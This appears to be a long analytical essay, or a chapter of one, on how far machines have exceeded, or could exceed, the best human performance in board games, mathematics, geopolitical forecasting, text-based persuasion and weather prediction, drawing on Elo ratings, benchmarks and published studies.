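The best move in chess follows from the rules and the position on the board, so an ideal reasoner could play perfectly after reading the rules once, without running any experiments. The same is true of draughts and Go, and most of pure mathematics is similar. In these subjects, a machine never lacks data the way it did with three frames of a falling apple, so any distance between people and the ceiling comes from the limits of their thinking. This makes them the most favourable cases for the large-room claim, and they also have the best records.

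### From beginner to champion

The crossing time is how long machines take to go from a modest human level to the best human level at a task. AI Impacts has estimated it for three board games.

| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |

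For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from the first program that could play a complete game, which was rated about 800, the level of a human beginner. It counts to the point when the program Rybka reached 2,902, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one short match doesn't show which player was stronger overall, and counting only to that match would still give 40 years. The starting point is less certain because it comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. A second chart, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950.

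The evidence on draughts is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. IBM's share price reportedly rose by fifteen points after shareholders saw it, which is one sign that it played at least as well as a beginner. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut championship four years later. The end point is a 1994 match between a program called Chinook and Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history. Chinook became champion when cancer forced Tinsley to withdraw after six draws, so the match didn't show that the program was the better player.

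Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games is a small sample, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports that a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could have won even 11 games in 100 against Ke Jie, the October version should have won at least half of its games against him.

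Chess programs improved at much the same pace before and after they passed the best human. They gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years up to 2006, or 43 a year. In the 20 years since, the best program has gained about 750, or 38 a year, though the two figures come from different rating lists. The long climb to champion level does not fit the idea that the human range is a tiny part of the whole scale. If it were, programs improving at a fairly steady pace should have gone from beginner to champion quickly and spent much longer above the champion.

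The games don't measure how large the human range is compared with the range of ability below it. Programs reached the beginner's level as soon as they could play at all, because a beginner already plays about as badly as the rules allow. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes people who don't seem to look even one move ahead. Mice and chimpanzees have no rating, so we can't infer from the long time programs took to pass through the human range whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein than to a mouse.

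Board games may also be unusual. AI Impacts says general intelligence might behave differently, for example because training affects it less. In the quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best one in 2011. But AI Impacts would be surprised if going from beginner to champion took less than four times as long.

### What slowed the machines down

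The main objection to the crossing times is that they measure the growth of computing power. A reader of Slate Star Codex explains that early chess programs looked at every possible sequence of moves up to a certain length. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, such a program can look one move further about every ten years. Programmers soon found ways to skip many sequences, which roughly halved that time. Strong human players calculate far less because they dismiss most moves at a glance.

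The hardware was slow. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2020), the best program on the Swedish rating list in 1984 was rated 1,631 and ran on a 4-megahertz processor. The program that passed the human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 megahertz. Better software would have helped too. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish would have played at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. So the programmers of the 1990s could have had a world-class program on desktop machines about a decade earlier if they had known how to write it.

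There is good reason not to expect the next crossing to take 49 years, because a new kind of program that arrives when computing power is plentiful could cross the human range much faster. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, overtook the best conventional program after four hours of playing against itself. That training used about 5,000 specialised processors, however, and followed 60 years of research into game-playing programs, so the crossing took four hours only if we don't count the earlier research.

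The reply gives less support to the narrow-range claim itself. If computing power doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, it grew about 20 million times while machines went from beginner to champion. Some of their progress came from better software, but a program that relies on search still needs enormously more computing power to play like a champion than like a beginner. The gap might be small for a program that played more like a person. The width of the human range, measured by the effort of building a machine, therefore depends on the kind of machine.

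Go programs made their final gains on human players quickly. In 1997, according to Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, the best program needed a head start of 11 stones (playing pieces) to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Alexander once thought this supported Yudkowsky's view that AI would pass quickly through the human range.

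But AlphaGo started near the top of the human range. In 2013 an earlier program, Crazy Stone, had beaten the former champion Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each step is worth roughly one stone. That makes 36 steps before the professional ranks begin, so AlphaGo covered only about the last tenth of the human range, after earlier programs had taken decades to cover the rest.

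The amount of hardware needed to play at that level then fell quickly. An early version of AlphaGo used about 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine.

### How far above the champion

Chess has a rating system that lets us compare the human range with the room above it. It is named after its inventor, the physicist Arpad Elo. A player scores 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, and if players A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, then

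expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

Elo ratings form a logarithmic scale. Two players with equal ratings expect half a point each per game. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times as much. About 120 points double the ratio, just as one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. By December 2026 he had fallen to 2,804 but was still the only player above 2,800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is partly responsible for the strength of today's best chess programs. Schüle's *CEGT* (2026), a rating list for chess programs, rates Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on one processor. Stockfish's developers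 report that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger in their own tests, which would put it as high as about 3,656, or 774 points above Carlsen's best.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | Ratio of expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) and Carlsen at his best | 2,082 | 160,000 to 1 |
| Average player (1,500) and Carlsen at his best | 1,382 | 2,900 to 1 |
| Professional (2,200) and Carlsen at his best | 682 | 51 to 1 |
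| Carlsen at his best and Stockfish 19 | 774 | 86 to 1 |

Carlsen at his best would expect to score about 1 per cent against Stockfish 19, which is two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games. Yet the Elo gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than two and a half times the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. If Yudkowsky's diagram showed chess in Elo points, the human range would take up nearly three quarters of the line from a beginner to the best machine.

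On this scale, the narrow-range claim fails for chess because the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is much smaller than the human range. The large-room claim still holds for anyone playing the machine, because the gap is large enough to make a contest pointless. Carlsen would do about as well against Stockfish as a good club player, rated about 2,100, would do against Carlsen.

The comparison also changes if we leave out beginners. Most arguments about superhuman science compare the best scientists with average scientists, who are already professionals. The gap between a professional chess player and Carlsen is 682 points, slightly smaller than the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

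### Ratings from separate pools

All of these figures depend on comparing people with machines, which Elo ratings don't strictly allow. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a group wouldn't change the formula's predictions for games within that group. People and programs form two groups that hardly ever play each other in rated games. Programmers' lists use numbers that look like human ratings, but how well the numbers on two lists match depends on the games or conventions that connect them.

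A single program's rating can differ by hundreds of points between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer Random chess and 3,829 in Chess324, two variants in which the pieces start on different squares. Schüle's figure for ordinary chess is hundreds of points lower than either. If the link between the human list and Schüle's were wrong by up to 200 points in either direction, the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish would be between 574 and 974 points, and Carlsen's expected score would be between 3.5 and 0.4 per cent. The human range would still be more than twice as long as that gap.

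Draws cause a different problem. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Wolfgang and Banks, 2024), a discussion of the same rating lists, Banks explains that the top programs search so deeply that they rarely beat each other. They draw most of their games, which squeezes their ratings together, and the same happens among the best human players. Suppose one program draws 90 games out of 100 against another and wins the other ten. It never loses, but it scores only 55 per cent, so the formula puts it just 35 points ahead.

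One remedy is to ignore draws. Schröder did this in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* and rated Stockfish 13 at 4,098, since it had won 1,157 games and lost 46. In the example above, this method would give no finite rating difference, because the weaker program never won. Ignoring draws makes small differences in skill easier to detect but makes the ratings worse at predicting results.

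Draws may also suggest that the players are near the ceiling. Most experts suspect that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If they are right, a perfect player couldn't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. AI Impacts knows of no upper bound for chess programs, but Stockfish can improve its score against the human champion only from 99 per cent to 100.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that both sides in draughts can force a draw from the starting position, 13 years after Chinook's match with Tinsley. Tinsley probably played close to perfectly, since he had won an earlier match against Chinook in 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. No machine could have beaten him by much unless it found ways to make him go wrong. AI Impacts makes the related point that a program with perfect play could still get better at beating people who play imperfectly.

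Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, would about equal the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time, or less than a fifth of a second if he had three minutes for a move. Nobody has tested this in a match with the champion, but it suggests that even where results can hardly improve, a machine can still reach them with far less thinking time.

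### Go in stones and in wins

The room for improvement above the best human Go player looks small or large depending on the unit. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start. Two stones are few compared with the 36 steps from a beginner to a top amateur, so by this measure nearly all of the known scale lies within the human range.

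The same room for improvement looks much larger when measured by win rates. A score of 89 to 11 corresponds to 363 Elo points, and AlphaGo gained that much in the five months after it beat Ke Jie. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) gives ratings of 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for the October 2017 version. By the Elo formula, the later version should outscore the earlier one by about 4,000 to 1. No match between the two was reported, but a smaller version of the later program, trained for only about three days, won all 100 of its games against the earlier one. A head start of two or three stones can therefore almost guarantee a win, because strong players rarely give back even a small advantage.

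These ratings came largely from games between related programs, and they don't measure blind spots that the programs share. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He used a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to look for weaknesses. The player slowly surrounds a group of the machine's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, which most human players would notice in time. So a machine can usually perform far better than the best people and still make a mistake that a beginner would avoid.

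### Olympiad medals

As with these games, a computer can explore mathematics without collecting data, and other people can check the result. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the best school pupils from each country have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. But AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants managed.

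A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, while five teenage contestants earned full marks.

The American mathematical olympiad shows how fast the change was. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark several models' proofs for the 2025 contest. The best model got about a quarter of the marks, and most of the others got less than 5 per cent. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had scored 97.6 per cent on that year's contest.

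This crossing is much shorter than the 49 years that chess took but, as with chess, its length depends on when you start counting. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic, which would be respectable work for a human beginner. If the crossing began then, it took about 70 years. The short crossing is that of language models, which started with plenty of computing power and had been trained on a large part of published mathematics.

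An olympiad can show that a machine has caught up with the best contestants, but not how far ahead it is. The highest possible score is 42, and a few teenagers reach it nearly every year. A model that could solve each problem in a second would get the same score as one that barely finished in time.

### Harder problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, scored 97.6 per cent. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

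The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some answers that Epoch marked wrong in 2025 may therefore have been right. But even if 42 per cent of Epoch's original Tier 4 answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 58 per cent, so the errors can't explain a score as low as 5 per cent. The scores also call for caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. The problems ask for a definite answer, such as a number, which a model can sometimes find without being able to prove it.

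Astra has probably passed every individual mathematician on FrontierMath, because the problems come from many specialised fields and nobody knows them all. In 2025 Epoch gave 23 of the problems, mostly from the easier tiers, to eight teams of mathematicians and students. The teams had four and a half hours and solved about 19 per cent on average. But somebody had to know the answer to each problem before it could go into the test, so a perfect score shows that a machine can match a different specialist on every question, a great advantage in breadth, but not that it can do anything in a given field that the field's own experts can't.

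### Problems that nobody had solved

To find out whether a machine can exceed the specialists, we need problems that they have tried and failed to solve. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Epoch tested models on 68 that were still open, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (about 3 per cent) in a run with a fixed budget.

The drop from 97.6 per cent to 3 is easy to misread because the lower score is on 68 open problems, which everyone who had tried them had failed to solve. The best human score on these problems was zero when the test began, so two solutions beat the human record. But many of Erdős's problems have had little attention, and any good specialist with a free month might have solved some of them. The 66 failures are also hard to interpret, since some of the problems may be far beyond any reasoner with a realistic amount of computing power. The result is about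 equally consistent with a machine slightly better than the best mathematicians and with one that is much better but needed a larger budget.

A single problem with a well-documented history can be more informative. Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in 1966. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, worked on problem 1196 for many years and consulted several leading experts. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof.

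Lichtman said that all work on the subject since a 1935 paper by Erdős had begun by turning the problem into one about probability. That step was so natural that mathematicians missed another route. The model took that route, using a function that number theorists have known for well over a century. Lichtman compared the route to a new chess opening that people had overlooked because it didn't suit their taste. He called the idea clever but stopped short of calling it original, since it didn't introduce a new concept.

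This is better evidence of superhuman hypothesis generation than any contest result, because the experts had the same information, plenty of time and a strong motive. It also shows that such an advance can be close to the human range. Once they had seen the idea, Lichtman, Terence Tao and other mathematicians understood it quickly and, with further help from AI, wrote a paper that used it to prove several more conjectures. The experts had lacked one good idea, which the model's proof supplied. We don't know how many more years they would have needed to find it themselves, which would measure the model's lead much better than the proof alone.

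In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of the primes, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

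Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Anyone can rerun that check, so these proofs don't require much trust in OpenAI. But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement someone has typed in. A mathematician still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and worth knowing. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and specialists will have to read those proofs line by line.

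If most of the manuscripts hold up, the model's output will far exceed that of any living mathematician. The extraordinarily prolific Erdős published about 1,500 papers in his life, and 722 would be nearly half that. But a company can produce manuscripts in bulk by running many copies of a model at once, the same advantage that a thousand copies of the chemist Brandt would have over Adler. The manuscripts on problems like number 1196, which we know first-rate people had worked on for years without solving, will best show how far the model can exceed the best mathematicians.

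## Forecasting, weather and persuasion: how much room is left above people

When an outcome depends on facts that nobody has yet, even an ideal reasoner can predict it poorly, and a good human forecaster may already do nearly as well. Someone who fails to predict an election, for example, may have reasoned perfectly from everything that anyone could know at the time. Mathematics is different, because a mathematician who fails to find a proof already has all the information the proof requires.

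### The best possible score

Forecasters of yes-or-no events usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

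If the true probability of an event is *q*, given all the available information, and a forecaster says *p*, then

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is uncertainty that nobody can remove without more information. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. For a fair coin, *q* is ½ and the first term is 0.25, which is the best score any reasoner can expect, and anyone can get it by answering 50 per cent. A superintelligence that gave heads a probability of 90 per cent would expect a worse score of 0.41.

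If 100 events each have a true probability of 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster always says 70 per cent and expects an average Brier score of 0.21. A good forecaster who always says 60 per cent expects 0.22, and someone who always says 50 per cent expects 0.25. The good forecaster has already made three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing, and perfect judgement would lower the score by only another 0.01.

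That ceiling applies only to the information the forecasters have. Suppose a local newspaper would reveal that half of the events have a probability of 90 per cent and the other half 50 per cent. A reader of the newspaper can expect a score of 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17. Reading it lowers the best possible expected score by 0.04, four times as much as the good forecaster would gain from perfect judgement. Machines may have a large advantage in finding and reading such sources. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a blog post by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes how the company's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board.

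The Brier score also barely reflects large differences between forecasts of rare events. If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the penalty is less than 0.0001. But the forecaster's odds are wrong by a factor of ten, or more than three bits, and an insurer who relied on them would charge far too much.

### Two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already near the best possible performance in several important tasks. They accept that machines can far outperform people where speed matters, as in chess, but believe that few real tasks are like that. They argue that many other tasks have high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people already do about as well as that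 error allows.

They name two such tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly if those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need some care to state precisely. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting, where events that people call 70 per cent likely don't happen 70 per cent of the time. The predictions also depend on which tools the trained humans can use. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who act with its help, and if the humans could consult any AI, a machine could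 beat them only when they made its forecasts worse. "Simple automated tools" presumably means something more modest, such as a program that averages a team's forecasts.

The predictions could also come true because AI forecasters stay too unskilled to outperform people, even if much better forecasts are possible.

### Machines against professional forecasters

Superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, are much better than regular forecasters by at least one measure. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only regular forecasters might have thought their results were the best the information allowed.

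The strictest comparisons between people and machines come from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In four successive quarters, a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports the results in a synthesis of these and other analyses.

| Quarter | AI team's score relative to the Pros | 95 per cent interval |
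|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Metaculus bases these scores on logarithms of probabilities, so we can convert them to bits. A score of −20 means that the machines typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did, a loss of roughly 0.3 bits per question. The gap didn't shrink during the year, but AI systems have improved a lot since. Metaculus (2026) said in February that the Pros were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

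ForecastBench mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that a program generates from databases, such as share prices. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A gap of that size would arise if the superforecasters always knew the true probability and the model was wrong by 14 percentage points on every question.

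By July 2026 the gap had almost gone. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about two times in five. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which combines the group's answers to each question.

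In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and seldom updating, and the Forecasting Research Institute has extrapolated from those results since then. Good Judgment points to controlled trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. This objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because that prediction is mainly about teams.

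Good Judgment also suspects that the machines copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each system the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had seen. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. We would see this pattern if market prices were near the ceiling on accuracy, but also if the best machine and the best people both relied heavily on the price.

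If prices were at the ceiling, nobody could make money from them except by luck. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. With bets at fair odds, the chance of doing this is at most about 1 in 55,000. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million people tried to do the same, as many as 18 could succeed by luck. Most users don't keep betting everything they have won, so skill is the more likely explanation, but one person's winnings don't show how far prices are from the ceiling.

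On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the spring Cup, Preseen's system came third, while a plain bot that Metaculus built from a Claude model ranked 33rd among 1,130 people. We can't tell from the final order how far ahead the winner was, and with several strong AIs entered, the winner was probably also lucky. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

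The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. For forecasting, "soon will be" is defensible, but the Cup doesn't falsify the prediction as worded, because its questions cover much more than geopolitics and it doesn't compare AI with a team of trained people who share their reasoning. ForecastBench has the same gap, and its results so far support parity better than an AI lead. Experts whom Scott Alexander interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

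A new match between a professional team and the best machines, on geopolitical questions alone, could settle the matter if it were long enough. The last of the four Metaculus comparisons had a margin of error of about 8.6 points either way. Establishing a lead of 5 points would take about three times as many questions, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of their number. The organisers would also have to agree beforehand whether a lead of 5 points is "meaningful".

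### Persuasion by text message

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, which showed how much ratings drift without persuasion.

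The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone argued for, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, before returning for a second experiment.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
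|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. The AI averaged 13.9, and none of the human persuaders reliably exceeded that. The best debater was 5.2 points above an ordinary person, and the AI's average was another 4 points above the best debater, so people were not near the ceiling for this task.

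But the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. A debater's average message had 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims, but this can't be the whole explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false. However, the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many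 and only tied with them, so the debaters seem to have been more persuasive with each claim, or with the rest of what they wrote.

Typing speed may therefore have held the debaters back more than any lack of skill. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a debater could have said nearly 240 words in the time it took to write 54. In a spoken conversation, a machine couldn't usefully talk much faster than a person, because its listener has to follow, so it would lose most of its advantage in volume. These experiments don't show whether it would keep a lead face to face.

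In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants received a £1 bonus and chatted with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

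The effects on opinions and donations both faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

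These results don't contradict the prediction as worded either. Changing an opinion about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. Giving away money is closer, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that kind of test. They discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and noted that people often donate of their own accord, so such a test doesn't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly to £1. They could also count slow typing among the minor weaknesses they wanted to allow for, and take the tie at human speed as support for the prediction.

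Their explanation holds up less well than their prediction. A persuader raised three times as much as professional canvassers from similar people, so the canvassers were not near a limit set by the randomness of donors. Such a limit may still exist when the stakes are high, because people resist far harder when a stranger wants their savings. Testing this directly would mean putting people at real risk.

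### When 160 methods fail

Narayanan had good reason to take irreducible error seriously, because he had co-written *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) with the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many others. It describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for several thousand American families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

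Even the best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and about a twentieth of the variation in evictions. They were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four variables. Salganik and colleagues also found that the error on a given outcome depended strongly on which family a team was trying to predict and weakly on the technique it used.

When nearly all the methods go wrong on the same families, the data probably lack something important about those families. For example, records that end when a child is nine can't include a car accident at 12. If the methods had gone wrong on different families, a team could have combined them to make better predictions, and the limit would have been partly in the methods.

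The 160 failures are strong evidence about what machine learning could get from those data, but weaker evidence about how predictable lives are. All the methods had to learn from about 2,000 families whose outcomes the teams could see, which is far too few to discover which combinations of 13,000 variables matter. An ideal reasoner with a good prior about family life might have found more in the same records.

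In principle, we could measure the ceiling directly by finding families with identical records and seeing how much their lives differ afterwards, since no reasoner that knows only the records could predict that difference. But with 13,000 variables, no two families match.

### Weather beyond two weeks

Unlike sociologists, meteorologists can measure how quickly small differences grow, at least in a computer simulation. They simulate the atmosphere twice from almost identical starting points and see how long it takes until the two versions are no more alike than the weather on two random days. In 1966 Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors in an early simulation doubled every five days, and extrapolated that the limit for forecasting was about two weeks.

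If errors always doubled every five days, every halving of the error in the starting data would add another five days to the forecast. The limit is firmer if small errors grow faster than large ones, as Edward Lorenz argued in 1969, because each halving then adds less time. If the first halving added three days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together could never add more than six days. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

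Machine learning has since shown that part of the error in ordinary forecasts came from the method. By one older estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, because a forecaster would have to wait for nearly the same weather to recur over half the globe. That estimate was right for forecasts that depend on such a match, but new models learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based simulations on many standard measures. They can use much shorter records because they learn patterns that recur in different places and combinations.

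In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested how much of the remaining error came from the starting data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they calculated how to adjust the data so that a forecast from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, would match the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data. They reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set, where the starting data was adjusted to match 32 days of weather, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

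Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowledge of the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the starting data. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to a different model, Pangu-Weather. At four days its error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so about a third of the gain carried over. The true share may be higher, because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted data.

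Better starting data would probably improve forecasts a good deal. It is much less certain that better data could extend forecasts past two weeks, because the new models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may be less sensitive to small disturbances than meteorologists had supposed. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models therefore learn how small movements affect large ones on average, but not the errors that small movements rapidly cause.

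Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. One of these models stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forward model. A model that can do this is missing some of the physics that limits forecasts. Something like the butterfly effect appeared when they ran versions of Pangu-Weather that take shorter steps and so include faster movements. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only two days with one-hour steps. We therefore can't infer the atmosphere's own limit on forecasting from how long a small error takes to grow in these models.

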